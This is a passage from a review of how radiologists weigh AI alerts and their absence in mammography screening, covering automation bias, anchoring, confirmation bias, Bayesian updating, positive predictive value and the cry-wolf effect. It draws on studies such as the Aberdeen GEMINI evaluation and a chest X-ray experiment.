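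The two comparisons have different weaknesses. In Nottingham, everyone read first without AI and then with it, so the results could reflect some other change between the rounds, such as readers remembering cases or becoming less willing to recall patients. The City researchers avoided that problem by using separate groups, but one group may have had better readers, and they added the second group only after the first produced unexpected results. Neither study's weaknesses could explain both findings, which makes it more likely that missing prompts cause people to miss cancers.

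Laboratory experiments have had similar results. *The message matters* summarises several in which people missed more cancers with CAD than without it when the software failed to mark the cancer or marked the wrong area. In that research, however, incorrect prompts also led to more false alarms, so the Nottingham readers' success with wrongly flagged women may not be typical.

### How readers can resist false alerts and still trust silence

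One likely reason for the difference is that an alert is much easier to check than the absence of one. A mark shows the reader where to look, and an experienced reader may need only a few seconds to recognise a harmless feature. To check that the software was right to mark nothing, the reader has to search all four images as carefully as they would without it.

Another possible reason is that in ordinary screening it makes sense to doubt alerts and trust their absence. In the London study, only about 12% of alerts were correct, while more than 99% of the women without an alert remained free of cancer. In the Nottingham test set, by contrast, about two-thirds of the women whom the software flagged had cancer, as did 14 of the 20 whom it did not flag at all. Readers who expected this set to resemble ordinary screening would have given far too much weight to the absence of an alert. They may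 not have learned that expectation from using AI, since Hall (2026) reports in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* that they had little experience with it.

There is some direct evidence that radiologists discount alerts from systems that often raise false alarms. *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology* describes an experiment in which participants estimated the probability of cancer after learning a CAD system's conclusion and its false-alarm rate. They took the false-alarm rate into account when the system called a mammogram positive, but not when it called one negative. Ignoring this rate matters less for negative results, because their reliability depends mostly on how many cancers the system misses. The experiment does not settle whether radiologists are sceptical enough when the system raises no alert.

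Another possibility is that the Nottingham readers were not resisting the false alerts. Both changes in their performance could have come from recalling fewer women when they used the software. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a healthy woman's mammogram on which the software marked three areas, scoring them 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers marked something for recall without AI, but only two did with it. The researchers counted the software's marks as a false alarm because the scores reached their threshold of 10. If the readers could see the scores, though, they may have found them reassuring. In that case, they trusted the software both when it gave low scores to healthy tissue and when it overlooked a cancer.

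Other research also suggests that AI can reassure readers into recalling fewer patients. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, which used a test set with a high proportion of cancers, AI support reduced sensitivity by 7% and increased specificity by 28%. It also shortened the average time for double-reading an examination from 21 seconds to 13. The reassurance can come from trust in the AI rather than another look at the image. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, ten residents read mammograms alone and then with AI. According to Dusunceli Atman and colleagues' summary, the AI changed the residents' confidence in 19.2% of readings, usually upwards. When their confidence changed but their BI-RADS category did not, they gave trust in the AI as the reason 83.4% of the time.

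Taib's team attributes the missed cancers to reduced searching, because readers' eyes paused less often on mammograms where the software had missed a cancer (0.44 times per second with AI, 0.47 without). That difference is only about one pause in a half-minute reading, which hardly seems enough to explain why the typical reader missed four or five more of the 14 cancers. Some readers may have looked straight at a cancer and taken the lack of a mark as evidence that it was harmless. If so, telling them to search more thoroughly would not have helped.

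### The likely size of the effect in practice

The fall in sensitivity from 71% to 39% applies only to cancers that the software misses, so its effect on overall detection depends on how many the software misses. In the London study, the AI system failed to flag about 20 of the 352 cancers that the original screening had found. If readers using that system lost the same proportion of unflagged cancers as the Nottingham readers, a little under half, they would miss about 9 more of the 352, or 2.6%. This is a rough illustration, since the London readers used a different system and the first reader never saw its output. It also leaves out any cancers that readers would find because of correct alerts.

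Those gains can outweigh the losses. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, 12 radiologists read 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer, and were better overall at distinguishing those with cancer from those without when they had AI. The researchers did not select cases for the software's errors. The MASAI trial provides stronger evidence because it took place in live screening. Sánchez reports that sensitivity was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% with standard double reading. If readers in the trial missed some cancers because the AI had not flagged them, the other effects of AI support more than made up for those misses.

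People also behave differently in tests. In the double-reading experiment, radiologists working without AI had much higher sensitivity and much lower specificity than the people who had originally screened the same women. They may have expected more cancers than usual, and a needless recall in a test harms no one. The Nottingham readers' unaided specificity of 21% on the false alarms probably has a similar cause, although these were also mammograms that the software had got wrong. Readers who already recall too many women can improve more easily by recalling fewer, so the improvement to 39% might not happen in a clinic.

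The effect of silence could grow, however, if a system gets worse without anyone noticing. In an editorial on the Nottingham study, quoted by Hall, Paola Clauser of the Medical University of Vienna warns that even experienced radiologists who are used to a reliable system might overlook changes after an update to the software or the mammography machine. The people who have to dismiss false alarms would notice a sudden increase in them, but a sudden increase in missed cancers might go unnoticed until women returned with symptoms.

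### What experience protects against

In all four experiments on wrong suggestions, more experienced people were less likely to follow them, but the size of the difference varied. In the aneurysm study, false marks had no measurable effect on the most experienced radiologists' ratings, but that group had only three people. In the Milan study, which had two radiologists at each level of experience, the least experienced followed 41.7% of the wrong suggestions that they saw first and the most experienced followed 30.0%. In Dratsch's study, even the very experienced radiologists misread most of the cases with wrong suggestions.

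Years of practice alone cannot explain these differences. The senior residents in the risk-estimate study were still in training, yet wrong advice barely affected them, while radiologists with an average of 15 years' experience did badly in Dratsch's experiment. The tasks probably matter. A resident who has read a description of a clearly malignant lump can tell that a low risk estimate is wrong. The boundary between two neighbouring BI-RADS categories is less clear, and a radiologist who is unsure may reasonably follow a suggestion. Experience should help most when the expert has enough information to recognise the system's mistake.

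This suggests that experience may be a poor defence against missed cancers, because the expert must first find what the system overlooked. Senior residents recommended the right next step in 24 of 25 readings of malignant cases with falsely low estimates, but the text already described what was on the images. The Nottingham readers had to find the cancers themselves, and their sensitivity fell sharply despite their long experience. The Nottingham study had no comparable group of novices, so experience may still have made the fall smaller.

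Experienced radiologists may also act on alerts they have correctly judged to be false. Two participants in the aneurysm study said they would feel compelled to follow up a finding marked by AI, even if they doubted it was an aneurysm, because of the possible legal consequences. Another said that referring doctors become uneasy when they hear about an AI finding, so the radiologist has to justify disagreeing with it. Kim and colleagues report that some of the more experienced readers might recommend further scans for this reason in practice, although the very experienced group did not recommend more scans in the experiment.

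## Why readers keep the judgement they have already made

A reader who has called a mammogram normal and then receives an alert has two pieces of evidence, the reading and the alert. To tell whether the reader gave the first judgement too much weight, researchers need to know how far the alert should have changed it. They can work this out with Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. In the most careful study of the question, radiologists revised their judgements towards an AI system's answer, but much less than they should have. Some reluctance to revise is justified, and the rest has several possible causes.

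### How far an alert should move a reader

The rule is easiest to apply to odds, which are the probability that a woman has cancer divided by the probability that she does not. The reader multiplies these odds by the alert's likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often the system flags women with cancer than women without it. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into an addition, and a weight, w, can then describe how much notice the reader takes of the alert:

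posterior log-odds = own log-odds + w × log likelihood ratio of the alert

The reader's own log-odds come from the first reading, and the posterior log-odds are the reader's belief after the alert. The weight the reader gives the alert is w, which is 1 for full weight and 0 if the reader ignores it. Under-reliance is a w below 1, and automation bias is a w above 1.

The Google system that Kelly and colleagues tested flagged 54.1% of women with cancer and 5.7% of women without, so the likelihood ratio of an alert was about 9.5. Suppose a reader calls a mammogram normal and thinks there is a 0.5% chance of cancer, which is odds of 1 to 199. After an alert, the odds should be 9.5 to 199, or a probability of about 4.6%. A reader with w = 0.5 would multiply the odds by only the square root of 9.5, about 3.1, and would end at about 1.5%, a third of the right figure.

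The absence of an alert is weaker evidence than an alert. The system gives no alert for 45.9% of women with cancer and 94.3% of women without it, a ratio of about 0.49, so the absence of an alert should lower the same reader's estimate of the chance of cancer from 0.5% to about 0.24%.

The decision to recall the woman also depends on the harm of false alarms, so a reader could revise their estimate all the way to 4.6% and still reasonably override the alert. Researchers therefore cannot estimate w from an override alone; they need to know what the reader believed before and after the alert.

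### Why the right move is often smaller

The ratio of 9.5 applies to all screened women, but this reader has already called the mammogram normal. If the woman has cancer, it is probably hard to see, since the reader would have noticed an obvious tumour. When the AI system also has trouble detecting such cancers, its alerts are less informative about women whose mammograms readers have called normal.

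Kelly and colleagues' results suggest that this overlap is large. The system flagged 91.3% of the cancers that the original screening had found, but only about 25% of the interval and next-round cancers that the screening had not found. If the system flags 25% of the cancers that remain after a normal reading and 5.7% of healthy women, the ratio of the two rates is about 4.4. The reader in the example should then raise their estimate of the chance of cancer to about 2.2%.

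| Weight given to the alert (w) | Probability of cancer if the ratio is 9.5 | Probability of cancer if the ratio is 4.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (full weight) | 4.6% | 2.2% |
| 0.5 | 1.5% | 1.0% |
| 0 (alert ignored) | 0.5% | 0.5% |

The lower ratio, 4.4, is a rough estimate and probably a little too low for a single reader. One reader also misses some cancers that a colleague would catch, and the AI system does better on those. The system and the reader probably share some false alarms, which would make the system's alerts rarer among the healthy women the reader has passed. A reader who raises the estimated chance of cancer from 0.5% to 1.5% after an alert appears to give it half its proper weight if the ratio is 9.5, but about three-quarters if it is 4.4. Researchers who use a system's published accuracy without allowing for the overlap will therefore make readers look more stubborn than they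 are.

A reader can also get further evidence by looking again at the area the system marked. Suppose that readers who look again still see nothing in half of the correctly marked cancers and in 90% of the false marks. Seeing nothing would then have a likelihood ratio of about 0.56, which would reduce the probability of cancer from 4.6% to 2.6%. So a reader who seems to have discounted the alert may have given it full weight and then found good reason to doubt it.

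### The weight radiologists gave to one AI system

The best estimate of w comes from a study of chest X-rays, *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026). In it, 227 radiologists read past cases from Stanford University's healthcare system, with and without predictions from an AI system called CheXpert. They gave a probability for each condition, and 68 of them read the same patients both ways, so the team could estimate how far the predictions moved those probabilities. The experiment is a poor guide to how accurate AI is now, because CheXpert dates from 2019 and the paper first circulated in 2023.

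The radiologists gave the AI's predictions a weight of 0.26 and their own readings a weight of 0.88. If a reader in the mammography example gave the alert a weight of 0.26 and their own reading full weight, their estimate would rise from 0.5% to only 0.9%.

The radiologists should have given the AI system more weight than that, since it was more accurate than 78% of them. The study measured accuracy against the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists, because many chest conditions have no definitive test. Open distrust does not seem to explain the low weight. Before the experiment, the radiologists had seen the system's results on fifty example patients, and in a survey at the end only 16% thought it was inaccurate.

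Agarwal and colleagues found a second error. The radiologists seemed to treat the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. A model in which radiologists allowed for this overlap gave an estimated weight on the AI of 0.53, but it fitted the data less well. The radiologists underweighted the AI in both models, though how much depended on how much new information the team assumed the AI's predictions contained.

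These errors help to explain why AI assistance did not improve the radiologists' accuracy on average. It helped when they had been unsure, but made them less accurate when they had been confident that a condition was absent. Accuracy also fell when the AI's prediction was uncertain, because radiologists treated the prediction as new evidence of disease, although it added little to what they had already seen. In some of these cases they would have been more accurate if they had kept their first judgement.

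Radiologists also varied widely around the average, and about 48% became more accurate with AI. According to Agarwal and colleagues, a 2026 analysis by Martin found that radiologists who judged their own accuracy more realistically gained more from AI. This suggests that overconfidence is one reason radiologists give AI little weight, although it does not show why they are overconfident.

### Anchoring on the first reading

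Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to the first information or judgement. In *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, Conti, Capetti and colleagues (2026) give the example of a woman with a known benign cyst who returns with a similar mass in the same place. The radiologist assumes it is the same cyst and does not account for its growth and newly irregular edges.

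If anchoring affects how readers use AI, those who judge the image first should stay close to their own opinion, while those who see the AI's answer first should stay close to that. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings on X-rays of 40 dogs. Eleven saw the AI's output with the image. The other eight entered provisional answers before seeing the output and could then revise them.

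Radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start reported 71% of the findings it flagged, compared with 65% for those who saw it later. With so few participants, this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07 on a one-sided test). Comparing findings just above and below the AI's threshold gives stronger evidence. The software displayed a score for every finding and added a red triangle if the score was 60% or more. A score of 61% is barely stronger evidence than a score of 59%, so the triangle should have made little difference. But at the threshold, the chance that a radiologist reported the finding jumped by 24 percentage points in the group that saw the output from the start and by 11 points in the other group.

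The provisional answers also allow a rough estimate of the flags' influence at each stage. The later group added 47 AI-flagged findings that they had not originally reported, which raised the share of flagged findings they reported from about 61% to 65%. If the other group would also have reported about 61% without help, flags shown at the start raised the share by around ten points, compared with four points for flags shown afterwards.

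However, seeing the AI's output first made the radiologists only slightly more accurate overall (91% compared with 90%). Only about half of the findings the AI flagged were really there, according to the majority of the radiologists who had labelled the images. Forming an opinion first helped radiologists avoid some of the AI's mistakes, but it also made them miss some of its corrections. On findings where experts rarely disagree, they were right more often than the group that saw the output first when the AI was wrong (66% compared with 62%), and less often when it was right (94% compared with 96%).

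Experiments with members of the public have had mixed results. According to Fogliato and colleagues, one found that people who answered first relied less on wrong AI advice, while another found no anchoring. Experts may differ because they have settled habits for making these decisions.

### Evidence that fits a choice already made

Anchoring makes people slow to respond to any new evidence. They may also respond differently to evidence depending on whether it supports their choice. In *Confirmation Bias through Selective Overweighting of Choice-Consistent Evidence*, Talluri, Urai and colleagues (2018) showed participants two clouds of moving dots, one after the other. Participants made a two-way choice about the direction of the first cloud, then estimated the average direction of both after seeing the second. The second cloud influenced this estimate more when it fitted the choice they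 had made.

Confidence seems to strengthen this effect. In *Confidence drives a neural confirmation bias*, Rollwage, Loosen and colleagues (2020) asked participants to make a decision about moving dots, then recorded their brain activity while they saw further evidence. When participants were highly confident, their brains responded more strongly to evidence that supported the decision and hardly at all to evidence against it. Participants had no professional reputation to defend in this task, so the bias does not require pride or distrust of an adviser.

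In the update rule, such people have a larger w for evidence that agrees with them. A reader who has called a mammogram normal would give too little weight to an alert and too much to its absence. With a weight of 0.5 for alerts and 1.5 for silence, the reader in the example would move from 0.5% to 1.5% after an alert, instead of the correct 4.6%, and to 0.17% after silence, instead of the correct 0.24%. The error is much larger after an alert but affects far more women after silence.

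A dot experiment lasts seconds and involves no patients, so it is weak evidence about clinics. Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024), in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, looked for the same bias in 28 pathology experts. The participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, a routine task on which pathologists often disagree. At least two weeks later, they repeated the estimates with an AI prediction on the screen. Each round had a time limit for half of the images.

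Participants' second estimates were closer to the AI's prediction when it resembled their own mistaken first estimate. Participants also gave different weights to predictions that agreed and disagreed with them, and became more confident when the AI agreed. Rosbach and colleagues call this false confirmation: a person and an AI make the same error, and the person takes the agreement as proof. The closeness of the second estimates doesn't by itself show that the AI influenced the pathologists, because those who ignored it and repeated their first estimate would also end up close to any prediction that resembled it. The rise in confidence is harder to explain this way, though some rise would be reasonable if the AI's errors were independent of the pathologist's.

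Rosbach and colleagues expected time pressure to worsen confirmation bias. They cite research in which criminal investigators relied more on their existing beliefs under time pressure, and another experiment in which time pressure increased confirmation bias in legal judgements. The pathologists did rely more on the AI when they were short of time, but the AI's agreement with their first estimate seemed to matter less. Perhaps they had too little time to form a firm opinion and so accepted the AI's number. Hurried readers may therefore be less likely to keep their first judgement and more likely to accept a wrong one from the AI.

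False confirmation may account for many errors. Rosbach and colleagues describe an experiment by Rosenbacke in which doctors assessed the risk of recurrent ear infections with help from AI. When the AI agreed with a wrong diagnosis, almost none of the doctors changed it, and these cases made up two-thirds of all the errors in the study. Doctors have little reason to reconsider a diagnosis that the AI has just supported.

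The ten residents in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* often became more confident without changing their BI-RADS category, and usually said this was because they trusted the AI. Four weeks after their unaided readings, they saw the AI's output alongside their original categories and confidence scores. They changed the category in 9.7% of readings and only their confidence in another 14.6%.

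The residents' confidence increased much more than their accuracy. The share of readings they scored 4 or 5 out of 5 for confidence rose from 70.0% to 81.3%, while exact agreement with two expert radiologists rose from 46.6% to 47.6%. When residents changed a category, they moved closer to the experts in 61% of cases and further away in 37%.

The study can't show how much of the extra confidence came from the AI, because no resident did a second reading without it, and people may feel surer simply from seeing a case again. The residents also had only three reasons to choose from: an overlooked finding, trust in the AI over their initial judgement, or something else. None of these quite fitted a resident who had looked again and was satisfied, or who felt reassured because the AI agreed.

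The residents changed their minds less often when they were more confident to begin with. They changed the category in 27.0% of readings with an initial confidence score of 2, but in only 3.6% of those with an initial score of 5. This fits Rollwage's finding that confident people discount evidence against their decision. It could also be sensible behaviour, since people with good reason to be confident should change their minds less often. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to know whether residents at the highest level of confidence were right often enough to justify it.

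### Reasons the reader cannot see

People may also underweight advice because they know why they hold their own opinion but not why the adviser disagrees. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) proposed this explanation in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*. In their experiments, participants estimated facts such as the dates of historical events, saw another person's estimate and then gave a final answer. They gave more weight to their own estimates than to the adviser's, a tendency Yaniv and Kleinberger called egocentric discounting, and this made their final answers less accurate than they could have been.

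In mammography, a reader who has called an image normal may remember that the tissue was symmetrical and that a faint density looked the same three years ago. The AI system marks an area with a box and perhaps gives a score. The reader therefore knows several reasons to call the image normal and none for the alert, even though the system may have detected a pattern that predicts cancer well.

Readers can keep their initial judgement even when the AI explains its output, so missing reasons are not the whole problem. Rosbach and colleagues describe a study by Wysocki and others in which clinicians decided whether to admit cancer patients with COVID-19 to hospital or discharge them. The clinicians used the AI's explanations to justify their initial decisions when the two agreed, but did not abandon those decisions when the explanations contradicted them. An explanation is further evidence, which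 people can weigh as selectively as the advice itself.

Discounting also differs from confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits a choice already made. People who discount advice should move too little whether it supports or contradicts them, whereas people with confirmation bias should move too little only when it contradicts them. Agarwal's radiologists moved too little on average in both directions, and they lowered their estimates when the AI was confident that a condition was absent. The team also tested a rule under which radiologists only revised upwards, perhaps from fear of legal liability, but this rule fitted the data less well than general underweighting did. The test concerned the direction of the change, so it does not rule out a bias towards advice that agreed with the radiologist's first opinion.

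### Commitment to a recorded decision

Recording a decision may make it harder to change. Fogliato's later group changed only 70 of 10,560 provisional answers. The AI agreed with most of the provisional answers, but even when it disagreed, the readers changed only about 5% of them. The figures imply that they changed their answer roughly one time in ten when the AI had flagged a finding they had not reported.

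Fogliato and colleagues were surprised by how few answers changed. They suggest that a second step takes effort because radiologists must stop and reopen work they have just finished. Many of the eight spent little time looking at the AI's output, and together they found it useful for 17% of images, compared with 36% in the group that saw it from the start. Fogliato's team also cites research by Kirkebøen and others in which people who reversed a decision felt more regret, even when the reversal improved the outcome.

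Some of the answers that the radiologists kept were hardly decisions. The form preselected "no" for each of the 33 findings, so an unchanged "no" could mean that the radiologist had never considered that finding. Reluctance to do more work explains those cases better than attachment to an opinion.

Experienced people seem to change a recorded answer less often. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, showed X-rays of arms and hands to 54 student radiographers and 40 qualified ones. Participants gave an answer, saw a heatmap of the areas that had influenced the AI, and then its diagnosis. After the diagnosis, students said they had changed their minds in 32.7% of cases and qualified radiographers in 19.3%. In a further 27.0% of cases for students and 12.9% for qualified radiographers, they kept their answer but said the AI had made them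 reconsider it.

The qualified radiographers were reluctant to switch, but they still seemed to benefit from correct advice. When the AI was right, their accuracy rose by 14.7 percentage points and the students' by 13.0. When it was wrong, the radiographers' accuracy fell by 4.3 points and the students' by 9.6. The radiographers may therefore have been better than the students at choosing when to switch, although the study is too small to be sure.

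The switching rates also include cases in which the AI agreed with the participant, so they do not measure how often people kept their judgement when the AI disagreed. Rainey and colleagues collected the data in 2021 and deliberately used a system that performed poorly on realistic images, getting only 12 of the 21 examinations right. Many participants in the online test viewed the X-rays on their phones. Switching rates may be different with today's clinical systems.

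Commitment to an earlier reading cannot explain every dismissed alert. The London arbitrators had no recorded reading of their own to defend, yet they dismissed most of the alerts that correctly flagged cancers found later. Recording a decision also does not always make people keep it. Radiologists using the German safety net accepted nearly half of its alerts, while those in Fogliato's study accepted one in ten.

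Several differences could account for that gap. The German alerts were rare and required an answer, whereas the veterinary radiologists could leave their answers alone and move on to the next image. Accepting a German alert also led only to a consensus conference, and radiologists may find it much easier to concede that colleagues should take a look than to declare that their first reading was wrong.

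## False alarms, rare disease and the threshold for acting

An expert can sensibly dismiss nearly every alert about a rare disease, because most such alerts are wrong. In Aberdeen, senior readers dismissed 96% of an AI system's alerts about women whom routine screening had passed as normal (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*). Whether they were right depends on how likely the flagged women were to have cancer, and on how likely cancer has to be before a recall is worthwhile.

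### The positive predictive value of an alert

Three numbers determine the PPV of an alert: the system's sensitivity, its specificity, and the prevalence of the disease, which is the share of people who have it. The formula is:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

In the five screening services that Kelly and colleagues studied, 2,001 of 115,973 women had cancer within 39 months, a prevalence of 1.7%. The AI system's sensitivity was 54.1% and its specificity 94.3%, so it raised about 1,083 correct alerts and 6,496 wrong ones. The PPV was 14.3%, meaning that about one alert in seven was correct. Most alerts were wrong even though the system flagged only 5.7% of the women without cancer, because those women outnumbered the women with cancer by 57 to 1.

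When a disease is this rare, reducing false alarms raises the PPV more than finding more cancers does. If the system had flagged every cancer and the same number of healthy women, its PPV would have risen to only 24%. Halving the false alarms would have raised it to 25%, even if the system had found no more cancers.

In a test set where half the women have cancer, by contrast, alerts from a system with this sensitivity and specificity would be right 90% of the time. Dismissing most of them would be a serious mistake, even though a radiologist who did so in ordinary screening might be doing well.

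The PPV can also change after a clinic installs the system. Kelly's team set the operating point for two London services using mammograms from 2016, then ran the system in the background in 2023. It flagged 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers flagged 3.8% and 5.3%. The team reset the operating point after about two weeks, which lowered the system's rates to 6.7% and 10%. If a system flags twice as many women but finds the same cancers, its PPV halves, so readers who dismiss more of its alerts may be responding correctly to the change.

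### Alerts about mammograms already read as normal

The 14.3% applies to all screened women. An alert that contradicts a normal reading is less likely to be correct, because the reader has already identified many of the women with cancer.

The first human readers in Kelly's data flagged 43.7% of the women with cancer and 4.8% of those without. Among the 109,600 women whose mammograms they called normal, about 1,127 had cancer, a prevalence of 1.0%, compared with 1.7% among all the women. If the AI system were as good at finding these cancers as any others, about 9% of its alerts in this group would be correct.

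The PPV is probably lower than 9%, because the system misses some of the same cancers as human readers. At the 25% sensitivity it showed for cancers that routine screening had not found, the PPV would be 4.4%. The figure for a single normal reading should lie between 4.4% and 9%, assuming the system raised false alarms at its usual rate among women whose scans the reader had judged normal.

### When an alert is worth acting on

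Whether a 4% probability of cancer justifies a recall depends on how much harm each possible mistake would do. A false recall causes a healthy woman anxiety, puts her through further tests and takes up clinic time. The harm of missing a cancer depends on how much the later diagnosis worsens the woman's outcome.

Let p be the probability that a woman has cancer. If the reader recalls her, the expected cost of a mistake is (1 − p) × C(false recall). If the reader doesn't, it is p × C(missed disease). Recall is the better choice when it has the lower expected cost, which is when:

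p > C(false recall) / (C(false recall) + C(missed disease))

If missing a cancer is 20 times as bad as a false recall, the reader should recall any woman whose chance of cancer is above 1/21, or 4.8%. If it is 50 times as bad, the threshold is 2.0%, and at 100 times it is 1.0%.

Two readers who agree about the images can therefore disagree about recall because they weigh the harms differently or because they give the alert different weight. In the earlier example, an alert should raise the reader's estimate to 4.6% or to about 2.2%, depending on that overlap. If a missed cancer is considered 30 times as bad as a false recall, the threshold is 3.2%, so the higher estimate would justify recalling her and the lower one would not.

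This calculation can easily overstate the harm of a missed cancer. Most cancers that a reader misses by dismissing an alert will be found later anyway, so only the harm from the delay should count. Recalling a woman gains nothing if her tumour is still too small for further tests to find. Strictly, p should be the probability that a recall would lead to a useful diagnosis, which is lower than the probability that she will turn out to have cancer within three years.

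How sure a reader should be before accepting an alert also depends on what happens next. In the German safety net, accepting an alert led only to a consensus conference, so radiologists there should have accepted alerts at a lower probability of cancer. Their alerts were also more often correct. Of the 2,233 they saw, at least 204 (9%) led to a cancer diagnosis. For both reasons, sensible readers would accept more alerts in Germany than in Aberdeen, whatever they thought of AI.

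### 1,345 alerts in Aberdeen

The Aberdeen evaluation, called GEMINI, ran in NHS Grampian's routine breast screening service from February to October 2023. Two human readers examined each mammogram without seeing the output of Mia, an AI system made by Kheiron Medical Technologies, and a third settled any disagreement between them. If the final decision was not to recall the woman but Mia had flagged the mammogram for recall, the case went to a panel of two or three senior readers, who saw up to three areas that Mia had outlined.

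Routine screening found 106 cancers among 10,889 women. The AI system flagged 1,345 women, 12.4% of the total, whom routine screening had not recalled. The panel recalled 55 of them, and 11 of those 55 had cancer.

About 0.8% of these alerts therefore led to a cancer diagnosis. The system had flagged 14.6% of all the women, or about 1,590, so around 245 of its alerts must have been for women who were also recalled routinely. Even if those included all 106 routinely detected cancers, only 7.4% of all the system's alerts would have been on cancers diagnosed at that screen. The alerts that reached the panel were much less likely to be correct than the system's alerts in general.

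If the panel had accepted every alert, the share of women recalled would have risen from 4.5% to about 17%. Instead, the panel recalled only 55 women, and cancer was much more common among them than among all the women flagged. Of the 55, 20% had cancer, close to the 21.9% among women recalled by routine screening. With so few recalls, the true figure could be anywhere from about 12% to 32%, but nothing suggests that the panel recalled women on weaker evidence than usual.

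The panel also seems to have been open to changing an earlier decision. For four of the 11 cancers, an arbitrator had already decided against recall during routine screening. De Vries and colleagues had told the panel to recall women with subtle changes as well as those with plainly suspicious findings, which may have helped.

Most alerts were dismissed for reasons the reader could check. In 53.6% of the dismissed cases, there was no notable change from earlier mammograms, which this system did not use. In another 30.2% the marked area had benign features, and in 7.0% it contained calcium deposits in a blood vessel. The panel dismissed only 2.4% because it saw no lesion.

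Readers reviewed 63% of the cases in 30 seconds or less and recalled 0.8% of the women in that group, compared with 16.7% of the women whose cases took one to two minutes. They may have dismissed obvious false alarms quickly and spent longer on difficult cases, although a decision to recall may also take longer to make and record. Three of the 11 cancers were among the quick cases, so a short review did not always end in dismissal.

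### What happened to the dismissed cases

Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,290 women whose alerts the panel dismissed had cancer. They were not called back for further tests, and three-year follow-up for interval cancers was not available when the paper appeared in March 2026. De Vries and colleagues plan to monitor interval cancers through the screening centre's standard audit. The last mammograms were taken in October 2023, so three years have only just passed for the whole group.

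The audit will need to include cancers found at the next screening round to give a full count. In Kelly's five services, 789 cancers were found at the next screen and 336 between screens (interval cancers). Counting only interval cancers in Aberdeen could therefore miss most of the correct alerts that the panel dismissed.

Kelly's figures also allow a rough guess at the result. At the same rates, about 106 of the Aberdeen women would have had an interval or next-round cancer without the extra review. If Mia flagged a quarter of these cancers, or about 26, the panel found 11 and dismissed 15. Recalling all 1,290 dismissed women would then have been worthwhile only if a missed cancer was at least 85 times as bad as a false recall. But Mia flagged a much larger share of women than Google's system, so it may have caught more of these cancers. If it flagged 40% of them, the panel dismissed about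 31 correct alerts, and a missed cancer would need to be only about 41 times as bad as a false recall.

Neither estimate would show that the panel decided correctly about each woman, because a group of dismissed alerts can have a low average probability of cancer and still include several women with visibly suspicious areas. The low average shows only that dismissing 96% of alerts doesn't necessarily mean readers are ignoring the system.

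### Choosing a stricter operating point

De Vries and colleagues also calculated that, at a stricter operating point, the system would have sent 896 cases to the panel instead of 1,345. The panel would then have recalled 45 women instead of 55 and found 10 of the 11 cancers.

The looser setting therefore added 449 reviews and 10 recalls, and found one more cancer. By the rule for recall, this was worthwhile if finding that cancer justified nine false recalls and the time spent on the reviews, about 90% of which took a minute or less. A system that raises many false alarms can be useful if experts can dismiss them quickly and accurately, and a workflow built this way is designed to have a high override rate.

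This comparison assumes that the panel would have made the same decision about each woman at either setting. Readers who see 122 alerts for every cancer they find may examine each alert less carefully than readers who see 90. If frequent false alarms make readers careless, they could find at least as many cancers at the stricter setting as at the looser one.

### The cry-wolf effect

The cry-wolf effect is a tendency to ignore true alerts, or respond to them late, after too many false ones. It differs from sensibly accepting fewer alerts when the PPV is low. A reader who has stopped looking closely shows the effect, even if their override rate is the same as that of a reader who examines every marked area properly and dismisses 96% of them.

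Meyer, in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, distinguished compliance, which is acting when a warning system gives an alert, from reliance, which is not acting when it gives none. (This sense of "reliance" is narrower than the one in "under-reliance".) The distinction had emerged in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), which found that people did not make the best use of a warning system, whether or not its warnings were valid.

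In principle, false alarms should reduce compliance and missed problems should reduce reliance. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether these effects are separate. They had 32 students follow a moving target with a joystick while watching for failures on a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. One group had no aid and another had a perfect one. The third group's aid caught all 40 failures but raised 32 false alarms. The fourth group's aid raised no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures.

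False alarms hurt performance more than misses did. Students whose aid raised false alarms were worse at telling real failures from normal readings than those whose aid missed failures or those with no aid. They also followed the moving target less accurately than the group with the perfect aid, even when there was no alert. Dixon and colleagues concluded that the students were checking the gauge during these silent periods. The checks were unnecessary because this aid never missed a failure, and the researchers had told the students which kind of mistake it made. Misses seemed to affect only reliance.

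The experiment is weaker evidence that false alarms make people ignore correct alerts. Students whose aid raised false alarms still acted on 93% of its correct alerts, compared with 96% among students with the perfect aid. They also acted on 35% of the false alarms. Much of the harm came from students accepting false alarms and shifting attention from the other task to the gauge.

In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, student pilots complied less as a cockpit traffic display raised more false alerts. They also got better at a tracking task similar to flying, whereas Dixon's students got worse at tracking. The pilots may have begun to ignore the alerts and concentrated on flying, while Dixon's students kept going back to the gauge.

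Radiologists could respond either way. Some might search unmarked mammograms more carefully because they no longer trust the software, which would help them find cancers it misses. Others might give each mark only a glance. Surplus marks on a single mammogram, which may have distracted the London arbitrators, could have a similar effect within one case. Both experiments used students on short tasks, and Dixon's students learned after every 30-second trial whether they had been right. A radiologist may wait years to find out, so has much less chance to learn which alerts deserve attention.

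### False alerts in air traffic control

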